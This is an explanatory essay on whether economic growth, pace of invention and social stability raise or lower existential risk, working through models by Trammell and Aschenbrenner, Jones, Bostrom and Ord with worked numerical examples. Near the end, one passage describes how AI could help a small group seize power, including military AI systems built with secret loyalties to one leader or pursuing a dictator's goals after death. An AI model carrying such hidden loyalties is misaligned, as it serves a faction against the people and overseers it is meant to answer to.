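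With these values, greater patience also lowers the hazard more than greater wealth does. Late in the decline, doubling technology lowers the hazard by about 13%, while halving the planner's discount rate lowers it by about 43%. Growth has the larger effect only if gamma is above 3.

In the simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, which is clearly unrealistic because real governments already spend something. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the very first safety measures are extremely effective, spending begins while the hazard is still rising, and the long-run results stay the same.

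### The growth rate that minimises risk

In the 2024 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. In the December 2025 version, updated in January 2026, they instead ask which growth rate minimizes cumulative risk. They find that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth improves both consumption and the chance of survival up to that rate, but beyond it people have to choose between the two.

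The new version criticizes earlier models for assuming that existing technology poses no risk, which makes halting growth perfectly safe. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, quotes a passage on why the best growth rate may still be limited. Faster development reduces state risk, but it may increase transition risk if running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. The best rate then balances the two risks, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

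The growth rate that minimises risk can be positive and still be above or below 2%, depending on the sizes of the state risk and the transition risk. Suppose that crossing a dangerous stretch of technology at 2% growth involves a state risk of 0.10 and a transition risk of 0.025, and that doubling the growth rate halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk. The total risk is then 0.125 at 2% growth, 0.10 at 4%, and 0.125 again at 8%, so 4% is the safest rate. If the transition risk at 2% growth is instead 0.40, the safest rate is 1%.

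The result is therefore strong evidence against permanent stagnation, but much weaker evidence against choosing 1% growth over 2%. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh similarly reads the new version as showing that faster growth can raise or lower existential risk, depending on how it affects protection.

### Will the danger pass?

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) that people had mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without defending it well. The hypothesis matters because if the hazard stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century forever, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, and nothing people did about growth would secure a long future.

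Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the first part of their model does not meet Thorstad's objection, because it gives no reason for the hazard to fall. They answer him with the planner, arguing that even if every new technology adds danger, people who grow rich enough will have reason to buy safety faster than the danger rises. Thorstad had criticised an earlier draft for treating consumption as the source of existential risk, when people who fear AI or engineered pathogens mainly blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the newer model withstands this criticism because technology raises the hazard directly in it. They have shown that a time of perils can follow from ordinary economic assumptions, but Thorstad's doubt still applies to whether the world meets those assumptions.

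The joint paper grew out of a model that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. That model has the same inverted U and suggests that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. But if the danger grows strongly with the scale of the economy, and safety research brings rapidly diminishing returns, people in the model may be unable to avoid catastrophe at any growth rate. Nobody has measured either effect, and there have been no existential catastrophes from which to estimate them.

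The 2024 model excludes this bleak case by assuming that β is greater than α. That is reasonable for anyone deciding how fast to grow, because if catastrophe is certain at every speed, the choice of speed does not affect the outcome. But the exact values still matter a great deal when survival is possible. In the long run the hazard falls each year by:

growth rate × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

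The table applies this formula with 2% growth. To keep the rows comparable, the last column uses the same peak hazard of 0.18% a year in every row, followed by a decline at the long-run rate, although in the full model the peak would change as well.

| α | β | Gamma | Hazard halves every | Chance of long-run survival from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 173 years | 64% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 | 728 years | 15% |
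| 1 | 2 | 2 | 104 years | 76% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 589 years | 22% |
| 1 | 87 | 1.5 | 71 years | 83% |

Every row satisfies the conditions for survival, but the chance of survival ranges from 15% to 83%, so the 65% in the simulation is best read as an illustration. The last row uses the β implied by Shulman and Thornley's estimate. Even with safety that cheap, the hazard takes about seventy years to halve.

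### A world without a planner

In the discussion thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected to an early draft, saying that no planner sets the world's policy on risk. He argued that governments could already combine very low existential risk with high consumption if they could coordinate and understood the trade-offs. If they can't, the fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are, and wealth would then pay for larger arsenals as well as better safeguards.

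*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that recognising the risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, even for a well-meaning planner, because someone who expects humanity to end soon has less future to protect. The planner's v already includes this effect, which is small at today's assumed hazard. With a discount rate of 2%, a constant hazard of 0.1% a year lowers the value of the future by about 5%. A constant hazard of 2% a year would halve it, so the motive to buy safety would weaken as the danger grew.

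Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume ideal policy and that real policy may fall far short of it. They say slower growth would be safer only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer, more careful society sooner. They do not say how severe the failure would have to be, but their model can be used to make a rough estimate.

Suppose that governments copy the planner's policy exactly but always L years late. With the simulation's values, and once the planner is well into cutting consumption, the delay multiplies the hazard at each level of technology by exp(1.2 × g × L), where g is the growth rate. The time that people spend at each level is proportional to 1/g. Cumulative risk is therefore proportional to:

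exp(1.2 × g × L) / g

The safest growth rate is g = 1/(1.2 × L), where L is the number of years by which policy is late. That is about 8% a year if policy is 10 years late, about 4% if it is 20 years late, and about 2% if it is 40 years late.

At today's growth rates, slow government responses alone are a weak reason to slow growth, since governments would have to respond about four decades late before slower growth became safer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 23 years, though it left the largest arsenals in place. But if growth rose to 20% a year, a delay of just over four years would be enough to make slower growth safer. If governments never responded at all, the hazard would keep rising and humanity's chance of survival would be zero at any growth rate.

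### Flattening the peak

A contributor to the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubts that growing faster to get past the peak in risk makes sense if the peak is very high, as it might be with advanced AI. People could lower the peak by spending a larger share of their resources on safety while growth continues at the same pace. The contributor thinks most people who worry about existential risk are trying to do this rather than slow growth.

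If the hazard depends only on technology, crossing a peak in the hazard twice as fast halves the cumulative risk it adds, whatever its height, so a higher peak makes speed more valuable. Suppose the peak adds 2 to cumulative risk, which leaves a 13.5% chance of getting through it. Halving the time spent there raises that chance to 37%. Safety work that cuts the hazard by three quarters would instead raise it to 61%, and people can do such work without giving up growth in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also support measures to reduce risk now, provided the measures are well targeted and do little damage to broad technological progress.

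The objection is stronger when safety work takes time and people can do it before they reach the peak. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models this case numerically, using a laboratory developing AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, development again takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the alternative plan, the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year's wait it can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the freed computing power for more safety research.

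Under this plan the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is barely productive enough to keep the laboratory within Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from its services over five years. These figures again rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Cumulative risk falls from 1.39 to 0.08, a factor of about 17. Speed alone would achieve the same reduction only if the laboratory did 18 months of work in about one month and all the danger came from time spent with existing systems rather than from building new ones.

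## The case that pace changes dates, not the chance of survival

Faster growth shortens the time people spend with dangerous technologies, but it also leads them to invent new ones sooner. If most of the danger comes from inventing things, and people will eventually make the same inventions anyway, growing faster or slower may change the date of a catastrophe but not its probability.

### The urn of inventions

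Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

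He thinks it is an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't. His definition of destruction covers more than extinction. It includes any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The first nuclear test posed a transition risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the test, in 1945, proved them right. But in 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to release about 6 megatons, and it released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. A similar mistake about the atmosphere could have ended human history in 1945. Delaying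 the 1945 test by ten years would not have changed that risk unless somebody had used the time to check the calculation.

Other black balls would stay dangerous for longer. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The discovery itself might harm nobody, but anyone could then destroy a city until somebody found a defence. The claim that pace makes no difference fits the 1945 test much better than this case. It would also fit a discovery so destructive that collapse followed almost at once, because the date of the discovery would then determine the date of the collapse.

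Bostrom thinks timing can matter. If civilisation is gradually getting better at handling inventions that could destroy it, a delay gives it time to improve. It also helps if protective inventions arrive before the dangers they protect against. One invention may also make later ones more or less dangerous. For example, a century of progress in medicine has probably made a future engineered pandemic less deadly. But if inventions arrive in the same order at any speed, people will have the same defences against each new danger, so speed may not matter even though order does.

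### Ten risky inventions

Suppose ten inventions lie ahead, each with a 2% chance of ending humanity when people first try it, and nothing else is dangerous. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

The number of years doesn't appear in this calculation. If people make one invention a year, they face a 2% risk each year for ten years. If they make one every ten years, they face an average risk of about 0.2% a year for a century. The annual risk is about ten times lower in the slower world, but the chance of getting through all ten inventions is 82% in both.

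If people stop for good after the fifth of the ten inventions, their chance of survival is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Stopping helps because it avoids the risks of the other five, whereas slowing down only spreads the same ten risks over more years. A pause after the fifth invention doesn't help either if people later make the other five under the same conditions.

With a hundred such inventions instead of ten, the chance of survival would be 13%, and with an endless supply it would be zero at any pace. In that last case, humanity would have a long future only if people stopped inventing things or the later inventions were safer.

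### Jones's game of Russian roulette

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) argues that whether people would ever choose to stop doing research depends on how much they value extra consumption compared with staying alive. In the simplest version of his model, which also appears in a 2013 draft of the paper, each generation decides whether to do research. If it does, there is a small chance, π, that the research kills everyone in that generation. If the generation survives, its consumption, c, rises by a proportion g. If it does no research, its consumption stays the same and it faces no risk.

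They choose research when it gives them higher expected wellbeing:

(1 − π) × u(c × (1 + g)) > u(c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that people get from consuming c, and death counts as zero. For small changes this is roughly the same as:

g > π / (1 − π) × (value of life / consumption)

Both g and π are fixed, so the decision depends on the last term, the ratio of the value of a generation's life to its consumption. If gamma is 1 or more, this ratio rises as people grow richer. Eventually they have so much to lose, and gain so little from another increase in consumption, that even a small risk isn't worth taking.

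The table shows this calculation for research that raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of disaster. At a consumption level of 1, life is just worth living.

| Gamma | Consumption at which people stop research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never |
| 1 | About 12,500 |
| 1.5 | About 31 |
| 2 | 10 |

With gamma at 1.5, a society that starts with a consumption level of 2 does 29 rounds of research before it stops. It has a 75% chance of surviving all of them, whether a round takes one year or a hundred, so doing the same research more slowly doesn't make it more likely to survive. The best policy in this model is to do research while poor and stop when rich. Stopping makes the society safe only because the model leaves out any danger from earlier inventions.

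In Jones's simple model, a disaster kills one generation and another is born afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the same gamble as a risk of human extinction. They point out that catastrophe is avoidable in Jones's model if gamma is at least 1, while their own state-risk model requires gamma to be above 1. People in Jones's model become safe by giving up research, whereas people in theirs do so by keeping the economy growing and spending more on safety.

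Jones also built a fuller model in which scientists can work on saving lives as well as on raising consumption. As people grow richer, they move scientists and workers towards safety. This shift might slow consumption growth from 4% to 1% a year, for example, but never stops it, and total output need not slow with it.

### When speed itself changes the danger

Ten inventions may not carry the same total risk when people rush them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by adding the speed of invention to their hazard formula:

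hazard = d × A^α × V^ζ × x^β

V is the speed at which technology, A, advances. Zeta (ζ) measures how strongly the hazard responds to that speed. The other symbols mean the same as in their model of safety spending, where x is the share of potential consumption that people keep. If zeta is 0, speed has no effect on the yearly hazard and only state risk is left.

Suppose that safety policy, x, stays fixed and people invent things twice as fast. The yearly hazard is then 2^ζ times as high, but people cross each stretch of technology in half the time. The total risk of crossing it is therefore multiplied by:

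2^ζ / 2 = 2^(ζ − 1)

The table applies this to the ten inventions, which people have an 82% chance of surviving at the original speed.

| Zeta | Yearly hazard at double speed | Total risk at double speed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high | 87% |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged | 82% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as high | 1.4 times as high | 75% |
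| 2 | 4 times as high | Doubled | 67% |

Acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 1, makes no difference if ζ is 1, and raises risk if ζ is above 1. This holds for any value of α, so it doesn't matter whether later inventions are more or less dangerous than earlier ones.

A zeta of 1 means that each experiment carries its own risk, however many others are under way. For example, two laboratories on different continents might each have a small chance of an accident, without either accident making the other more likely. Jones's model has a zeta of 1 and an α of −1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, so every 1% advance in technology carries the same risk.

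Zeta is above 1 if experiments become more dangerous when people run many at once. Bomb designers learned of their mistake with lithium from the Castle Bravo test, but if five teams had fired similar bombs on the same morning, all five could have made the same mistake. Rapid invention might also leave inspectors with too little time for each laboratory, or bring two new technologies into use before anyone has studied how they interact.

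Zeta is below 1 if part of the danger is state risk, such as the risk from a published method for making viruses, because doubling the speed of research halves the time the world is exposed before it has a defence. In a world with both state risk and transition risk, where each experiment's risk is independent of the others, a small change of pace has the same effect as it would with a zeta between 0 and 1.

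Trammell and Aschenbrenner give no estimate of zeta, and it probably differs from one field to another. A value of exactly 1 is a convenient dividing line, but it seems unlikely to be the true value. Still, if zeta is close to 1, pace makes little difference to total risk. At 1.1, doubling the speed of invention would raise that risk by about 7%, which a modest improvement in safety could offset.

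Zeta also determines whether slowing down is a partial substitute for stopping. With a zeta of 1, total risk stays the same however slow progress is, and it falls only if some inventions never arrive. With a zeta of 2, halving the speed halves the total risk, so very slow progress is almost as safe as none.

### How safety policy moves the threshold

If people respond to faster invention by spending more on safety, acceleration can lower total risk even when zeta is well above 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner who chooses the best policy moves the threshold from 1 to:

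1 + β / (γ − 1)

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5. Suppose ζ = 2 and the speed of invention doubles for a short time, so people spend half as long at each level of technology. If policy stayed the same, the yearly hazard would quadruple and total risk would double. Instead, the planner cuts x by about 43%, which reduces the hazard to about a third of that level, or 1.3 times its original level. Total risk therefore falls by about a third.

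Cutting x by 43% is a very large response, since it means people consume 43% less for as long as the fast research continues. Even with a zeta of 1, the planner cuts consumption by 24% when the speed of invention doubles. It is hard to imagine a real government imposing cuts that large so that research could go faster. A government that made a much smaller cut would have a threshold closer to 1.

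The higher threshold also applies only if gamma is above 1, the acceleration is brief, and the planner has already begun to give up consumption for safety. Before then, the threshold remains 1. A longer acceleration also changes how much the future is worth, but it is unclear whether that value rises or falls, because faster invention brings danger immediately and extra consumption only later.

Within those conditions, the result holds for most ordinary values of gamma. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a brief acceleration lowers total risk whenever gamma is 2 or less, provided that α is no lower than its value in Jones's model and that survival is possible without consumption falling towards zero. A very high gamma weakens the result. When β = 2 and gamma is 5, for example, the threshold is only 1.5. People with a high gamma suffer more from a further cut in consumption, so the planner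 responds to faster invention with a smaller cut.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula probably understates the cost of protecting people from several experiments at once. If two experiments take place one after the other, halving the risk of both may mean giving up consumption in two periods, whereas the planner has to give it up only once if they take place together. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, because one system covers every laboratory, but it is wrong for protective equipment, which each laboratory has to buy for itself. Their transition-risk model is therefore better evidence that policy can change how speed affects risk than that faster growth is safe.

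### A year earlier

Even if pace has no effect on the chance of survival, faster development might give people better lives in the meantime. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord argues that the value of making all progress happen a year earlier depends on whether humanity also ends earlier.

Suppose humanity has ten years left, and the quality of life rises by one each year, from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. If all progress happens a year earlier, people skip the year with a quality of 1 and start at 2.

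| What happens | Quality of each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3 … 10 | 55 |
| Progress and the end both come a year earlier | 2, 3, 4 … 10 | 54 |
| Progress comes a year earlier, but the end stays put | 2, 3, 4 … 11 | 65 |

The last row assumes that quality would have reached 11 in the following year. With a fixed end, people exchange a year at today's quality for one at the final quality, but with a moving end, they lose the year at today's quality and gain nothing. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord shows that how quality changes between those two years makes almost no difference, because everything in between still happens, only earlier.

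A fixed end might be an asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun. A moving end could be sudden, such as a war fought with a future weapon, or gradual. Humanity might use up its resources early, or decline as its institutions became more bureaucratic.

Ord does not conclude that progress is bad. He says its supporters have shown how much it improved people's lives in the past, but not whether it also brings humanity's end closer. He thinks economists missed the problem partly because in many of their models progress continues forever, so there is always another, better year to bring forward. Many of the models also give less weight to later wellbeing, which makes an early end seem less bad.

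The case for faster progress could still hold if humanity's final years are much better than the present. If they are ten times as good, moving progress forward by a year has a positive expected value as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the date of the end is fixed. If they are a hundred times as good, the chance need only exceed 1%. These thresholds seem low, since humanity could easily have a 10% chance of surviving its own inventions. But if civilisation declines back to today's quality of life before a fixed end, moving progress forward gains nothing.

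Ord also notes that the answer can change if moving forward lets people skip a year of risk. If today's state risk is 0.1% a year, skipping a year loses one year at today's quality but makes everything after it about 0.1% more likely to happen. The skip is worthwhile if the expected future is worth more than about a thousand years like the present one. For someone who hopes humanity will last as long as a typical species, about a million years, the reduction in risk easily outweighs the lost year. If the only risk is transition risk, moving forward skips none of it, and the year is still lost.

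### Progress that levels off

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2014, a year after his exchange with Yudkowsky. He argued that progress has to level off eventually, and that people who live after that will have much the same quality of life whether it levels off a century earlier or later. He agreed that better technology improves people's lives and helps them develop still better technology, but he didn't think the benefits of progress so far show that speeding it up would be very valuable for the future.

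Growth can't continue forever. At 2% a year, output would grow by a factor of about 10^86 in ten thousand years, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Humanity might last much longer than ten thousand years.

Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People alive in the following century would have much better lives, but the same events would happen afterwards, a hundred years sooner. He also thought that humanity creates nearly all the problems that could permanently damage its future. Faster progress would help people deal with these problems, but it would also bring them forward at almost the same rate. Being richer helps, but a society that grew half as fast would be just as rich when each problem arrived.

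In the discussion that followed, a commenter objected that asteroids and supervolcanoes can strike at any level of technology, and a more advanced society would be better prepared for them. Christiano accepted the principle but put this risk at less than 0.01% a year. An extra year of progress removes about one year of that risk, so the benefit is small. Snyder-Beattie's upper bound for natural extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, would make the benefit even smaller.

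A related argument is that progress will level off soon. Over the long run, the growth rate of world output has tended to rise as the economy has grown. If that trend continued, growth would become extreme within this century and then run into physical limits. Extra growth today might mean reaching those limits in 2046 rather than 2047. People would be vastly richer in 2046 than otherwise, but almost no better off in later years. The argument fails if growth settles at a steady rate and continues for thousands of years, because a head start would then keep producing large gains.

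How a head start compares with a reduction in risk depends heavily on which of these shapes growth takes. If the value of each year grows by 2% until a fixed end, arriving a year early raises the total value of the future by about 2%. If value levels off and stays level for a million years, the same head start adds only about one part in a million. In a thread summarizing the chapters of *Essays on Longtermism*, Ord says that advancing progress can compete with reducing risk if value grows exponentially until the end, but that this is unlikely over the very long run.

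### What happens in the meantime

Pace still matters to people who are alive during the transition, because slower growth would leave many of them poorer. Christiano thought progress might be the most important consideration for anyone concerned only with the next hundred years, or even five hundred. He was also uncomfortable with harming people today, and their children and grandchildren, for the sake of a distant future.

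The same people may also live longer if dangerous inventions arrive later. In the example with ten inventions, a world that makes one every ten years can expect to survive for about 91 of the next 100 years, compared with about 83 for a world that makes all ten in the first decade. Both have an 82% chance of reaching the end of the century, but catastrophe, if it happens, usually comes later in the slower world. But people in the slower world also wait longer for any benefits from the inventions.

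Delay also lowers the chance of survival if the world is already dangerous. Suppose there is also a state risk of 0.1% a year, which ends when people make the tenth invention. The chance of surviving until then is 81% if the inventions take ten years and 74% if they take a hundred. Stopping after five inventions also looks less safe. A world that makes five in five years and then stops is at first clearly more likely to have survived than one that makes all ten in a decade. But its state risk never ends, and after about 110 years it has lost that advantage.

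With a state risk of only 0.01% a year, the faster world would have an 82% chance of surviving and the slower one 81%, so pace would hardly matter. Even at 0.1%, the faster world could easily lose its advantage. The two worlds would be equally likely to survive if making the inventions ten times as fast raised the risk of each one from 2% to about 2.9%, which corresponds to a zeta of about 1.16 for the inventions themselves.

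## The case that social stability lowers existential risk

If the pace of development matters little, the state of the world when a dangerous invention arrives may matter more than the date. Two worlds could learn to make the same deadly virus in the same year. In one, the great powers share data on outbreaks and inspect one another's laboratories, while in the other they expect war soon and each suspects the others of planning to use the virus first.

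People who think stability protects humanity argue roughly as follows:

1. Instability makes major war, arms races, loss of control over weapons and failed cooperation more likely.
2. Each of these raises existential risk, even if it would never end humanity by itself.
3. Stability therefore lowers existential risk, provided it doesn't bring new dangers that are just as large.

Part of the first premise is true by definition, because a major war is a form of instability. The rest of the premise needs evidence, and so does the proviso in the third line, which faces the most serious objections.

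### Risk factors and security factors

Ord made the second premise more exact in *The Precipice* (2020). An existential risk, such as an engineered pandemic, could destroy humanity's prospects directly. A risk factor raises total existential risk by any route, and a security factor lowers it. To measure a risk factor, Ord compares the total risk over the coming century with what it would be without the factor.

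In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord imagined pressing a button that ruled out any war between great powers, and guessed that this would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total at 1 in 6, a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than he attributes to asteroids and volcanoes. These are rough judgements, and Ord warns in *The Precipice* (quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*) that its figures show only the right order of magnitude.

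The contributions of different risk factors can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe would happen only if a country had a secret bioweapons programme and went to war. Either ending the programme or keeping the peace would prevent it, so the full risk of that catastrophe counts towards both factors.

### How much risk does a war add?

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century. If the war happens, the chance of existential catastrophe is 5%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 1%. The total risk is:

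0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 1% = 1.8%

If diplomacy halves the chance of war, the total becomes:

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%

The reduction of 0.4 percentage points is the fall in the chance of war (10 points) multiplied by the extra risk that a war brings (4 points). The table shows the reduction for other values of these two inputs.

| Inputs | Total risk | Total if the chance of war halves | Reduction in points |
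|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.4 |
| Chance of war is 40% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| Risk with a war is 20% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| Risk with a war is 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.05% | 0.05 |
| Risk is 7% with a war and 3% without | 3.8% | 3.4% | 0.4 |

The result depends most on how much existential risk a war would add, because that is much harder to estimate than the chance of war. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats anything from 10% to 50% as a reasonable estimate of the chance of a great power war in the coming decades, a fivefold range. Its estimate of the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century runs from 0.05% to 2%, a fortyfold range.

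The calculation also leaves out how the fear of war raises risk in peacetime. If calmer relations halve the chance of war and also lower the risk without a war from 1% to 0.9%, the total risk falls to about 1.3%. Ord's estimate of a tenth includes this effect, since he expects countries with no prospect of fighting one another to build fewer weapons and cooperate more. This may be partly why his figure is near the top of the 80,000 Hours range.

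### From tension to nuclear war

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane on its way to collect data on Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. The pilot turned back before the fighters met. Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether the flight was a provocation. In a calmer month, the same mistake would probably have led only to a diplomatic complaint. Tension makes leaders more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and nuclear missiles leave them little time to check.

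The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, but this danger may not have passed. 80,000 Hours points out that they fought about two such wars a century over the previous five hundred years. At that rate, there would be a 20% chance of eighty years without one. The long peace could therefore be the result of nuclear deterrence, trade and democracy, or largely of luck.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistical model of wars since 1816 implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. Over a century with fifty wars, the total risk would be 1.5%. 80,000 Hours considers this estimate too high, because it requires extrapolating to a war more than a hundred times as deadly as the Second World War. A contributor to the discussion of *How bad could a war get* similarly saw no strong technological reason to think that a war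 could cause extinction.

The best-known way a nuclear war could lead to something worse is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, poppinfresh (2022) cites an estimate that an American-Russian nuclear exchange would have an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, but lowers it to about 5% because the underlying research is disputed. Many people would probably survive even a severe nuclear winter. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord writes that scientists know of no way a war with current arsenals would lead to extinction, but he expects the arsenals to grow.

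The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, without any war between the countries that built most of them. If the next arms race is in engineered pathogens or military AI, international tension could do more harm by leading people to invent new weapons than by leading them to use existing ones.

Tension could also have benefits. As poppinfresh notes, frightened governments invest in defences, which may help against accidents as well as attacks. Countries that distrust one another are also less likely to adopt the same mistaken policy. poppinfresh was too unsure of the net effect to include it in a numerical model. That model puts the risk of an existential disaster from great-power war before 2100 at 1% to 2%.

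### Custody of weapons and pathogens

Warheads and virus samples stay secure only while somebody pays the guards, keeps the records and repairs the freezers. A collapsing state may stop doing all of this. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia and three other new countries had nuclear weapons on their soil. Russia had collected the other three countries' weapons by the end of 1996, and American money helped to secure and dismantle weapons. This took years of cooperation, which might not be possible after another collapse.

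Stability helps keep dangerous materials under someone's control, but a stable government can still be a careless or dishonest custodian. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went on developing bioweapons for decades, and leaks from its facilities killed dozens of people. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a high-security laboratory in Britain through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later.

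### Long plans and lasting treaties

A government that may soon fall has little reason to pay for protection that will take years to build. If rebels have a 20% chance of overthrowing a government each year, it has an 11% chance of lasting a decade. If the yearly chance is 2%, that rises to 82%. A ten-year programme to detect new diseases makes much more sense for the more stable government.

This kind of security makes long-term planning possible, but politicians may still not do it. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), Ord complains that even visionary people rarely think more than three election cycles ahead. He suggests institutions that represent future generations, such as the commissioner in Wales who can demand answers from the government on their behalf.

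Treaties against dangerous weapons also need to outlast the governments that sign them. President Trump intended to let New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expire in 2021, but the incoming Biden administration extended it at the last minute. The treaty allowed no further extension and expired in February 2026. An orderly American election had made the 2021 extension possible, but orderly elections couldn't produce a successor while the two countries were on opposite sides of the war in Ukraine. Russia's delegation also reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, after the invasion had worsened relations. Treaties therefore seem to depend more on peace between countries than on order within them.

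Even peacetime treaties can encourage the weapons programmes they are meant to prevent. An earlier treaty against bioweapons inspired Japan's bioweapons programme in the Second World War, on the reasoning that if Western powers wanted to outlaw such weapons, the weapons must be worth having.

### Recovery after a disaster

A stable world would have more undamaged countries to help the rest rebuild after a catastrophe. After the Second World War, the United States spent the equivalent of $150 billion today on the Marshall Plan for western Europe. 80,000 Hours estimates that recovering from a much larger war could cost tens of trillions of dollars, with fewer working economies left to pay. Its best guess is that humanity would eventually rebuild, though other dangers could strike in the meantime. This optimism has some historical support because, according to poppinfresh, neither world war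 is noticeable on a graph of world population.

Ord doubts that double catastrophes add much to total existential risk. If two unrelated disasters each have a 1% chance, the chance of both is only 0.01%. The chance is higher if one disaster makes the other more likely. If a war with a 1% chance would leave survivors with a 10% chance of a terrible pandemic, the chance of both is 0.1%. Recovery therefore matters most after disasters that destroy the defences against the next one. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he found it hard to construct cases of linked disasters with large probabilities, but that few people had tried.

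### A tyranny that never ends

A government that crushed all opposition forever would be perfectly stable. It would also be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive but permanently lose any chance of a better future. Ord calls this "a world in chains".

In an Econlib excerpt (2008) from his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* estimates the risk at below 1% over roughly the next century, multiplying rough guesses at the chances that technology will make permanent rule possible, that someone will attempt it and that they will succeed.

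Past tyrannies have fallen to foreign enemies, as the Nazis did after 12 years in power, or to resistance at home or the death of a leader. Caplan regards succession as the key to a regime's survival, because a new leader may not share the old one's beliefs. He wrote on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state can't isolate its future leaders while free countries exist, because it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. But if it lets future leaders learn from abroad, they may lose faith in the regime. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate everybody. Advanced AI might also solve the succession problem by pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death.

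Bostrom writes, in a passage quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many of civilisation's vulnerabilities, though he also discusses their dangers. Caplan fears that people who turn to world government for protection could bring about something worse. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies would have no other country to move to.

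In the invented figures for war, ending great-power war altogether would lower the total risk from 1.8% to 1%. A world government that achieved this would still do more harm than good if it raised the risk of permanent tyranny by more than 0.8 percentage points, say from 0.5% to over 1.3%. That seems quite possible for an institution with no rivals and the power to watch everyone. Peace among many independent countries doesn't carry the same danger, because each country would still have rivals.

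Instability can also lead to permanent tyranny. The winner of a major war could impose its rule on the losers, or a small group could seize power in a coup. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how AI could help such a group, for example if developers made military systems loyal to one leader or gave them secret loyalties. The usual definition of stability would count the coup as instability because it would be violent or lawless, but would not count the regime that followed, which might last indefinitely.

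### Faster research and useful upheavals

Peaceful countries have the money, laboratories and secure supply chains that advanced research requires. Stability could therefore bring dangerous inventions sooner. A civil war in a country with many AI companies would probably delay AI more than any regulation has.

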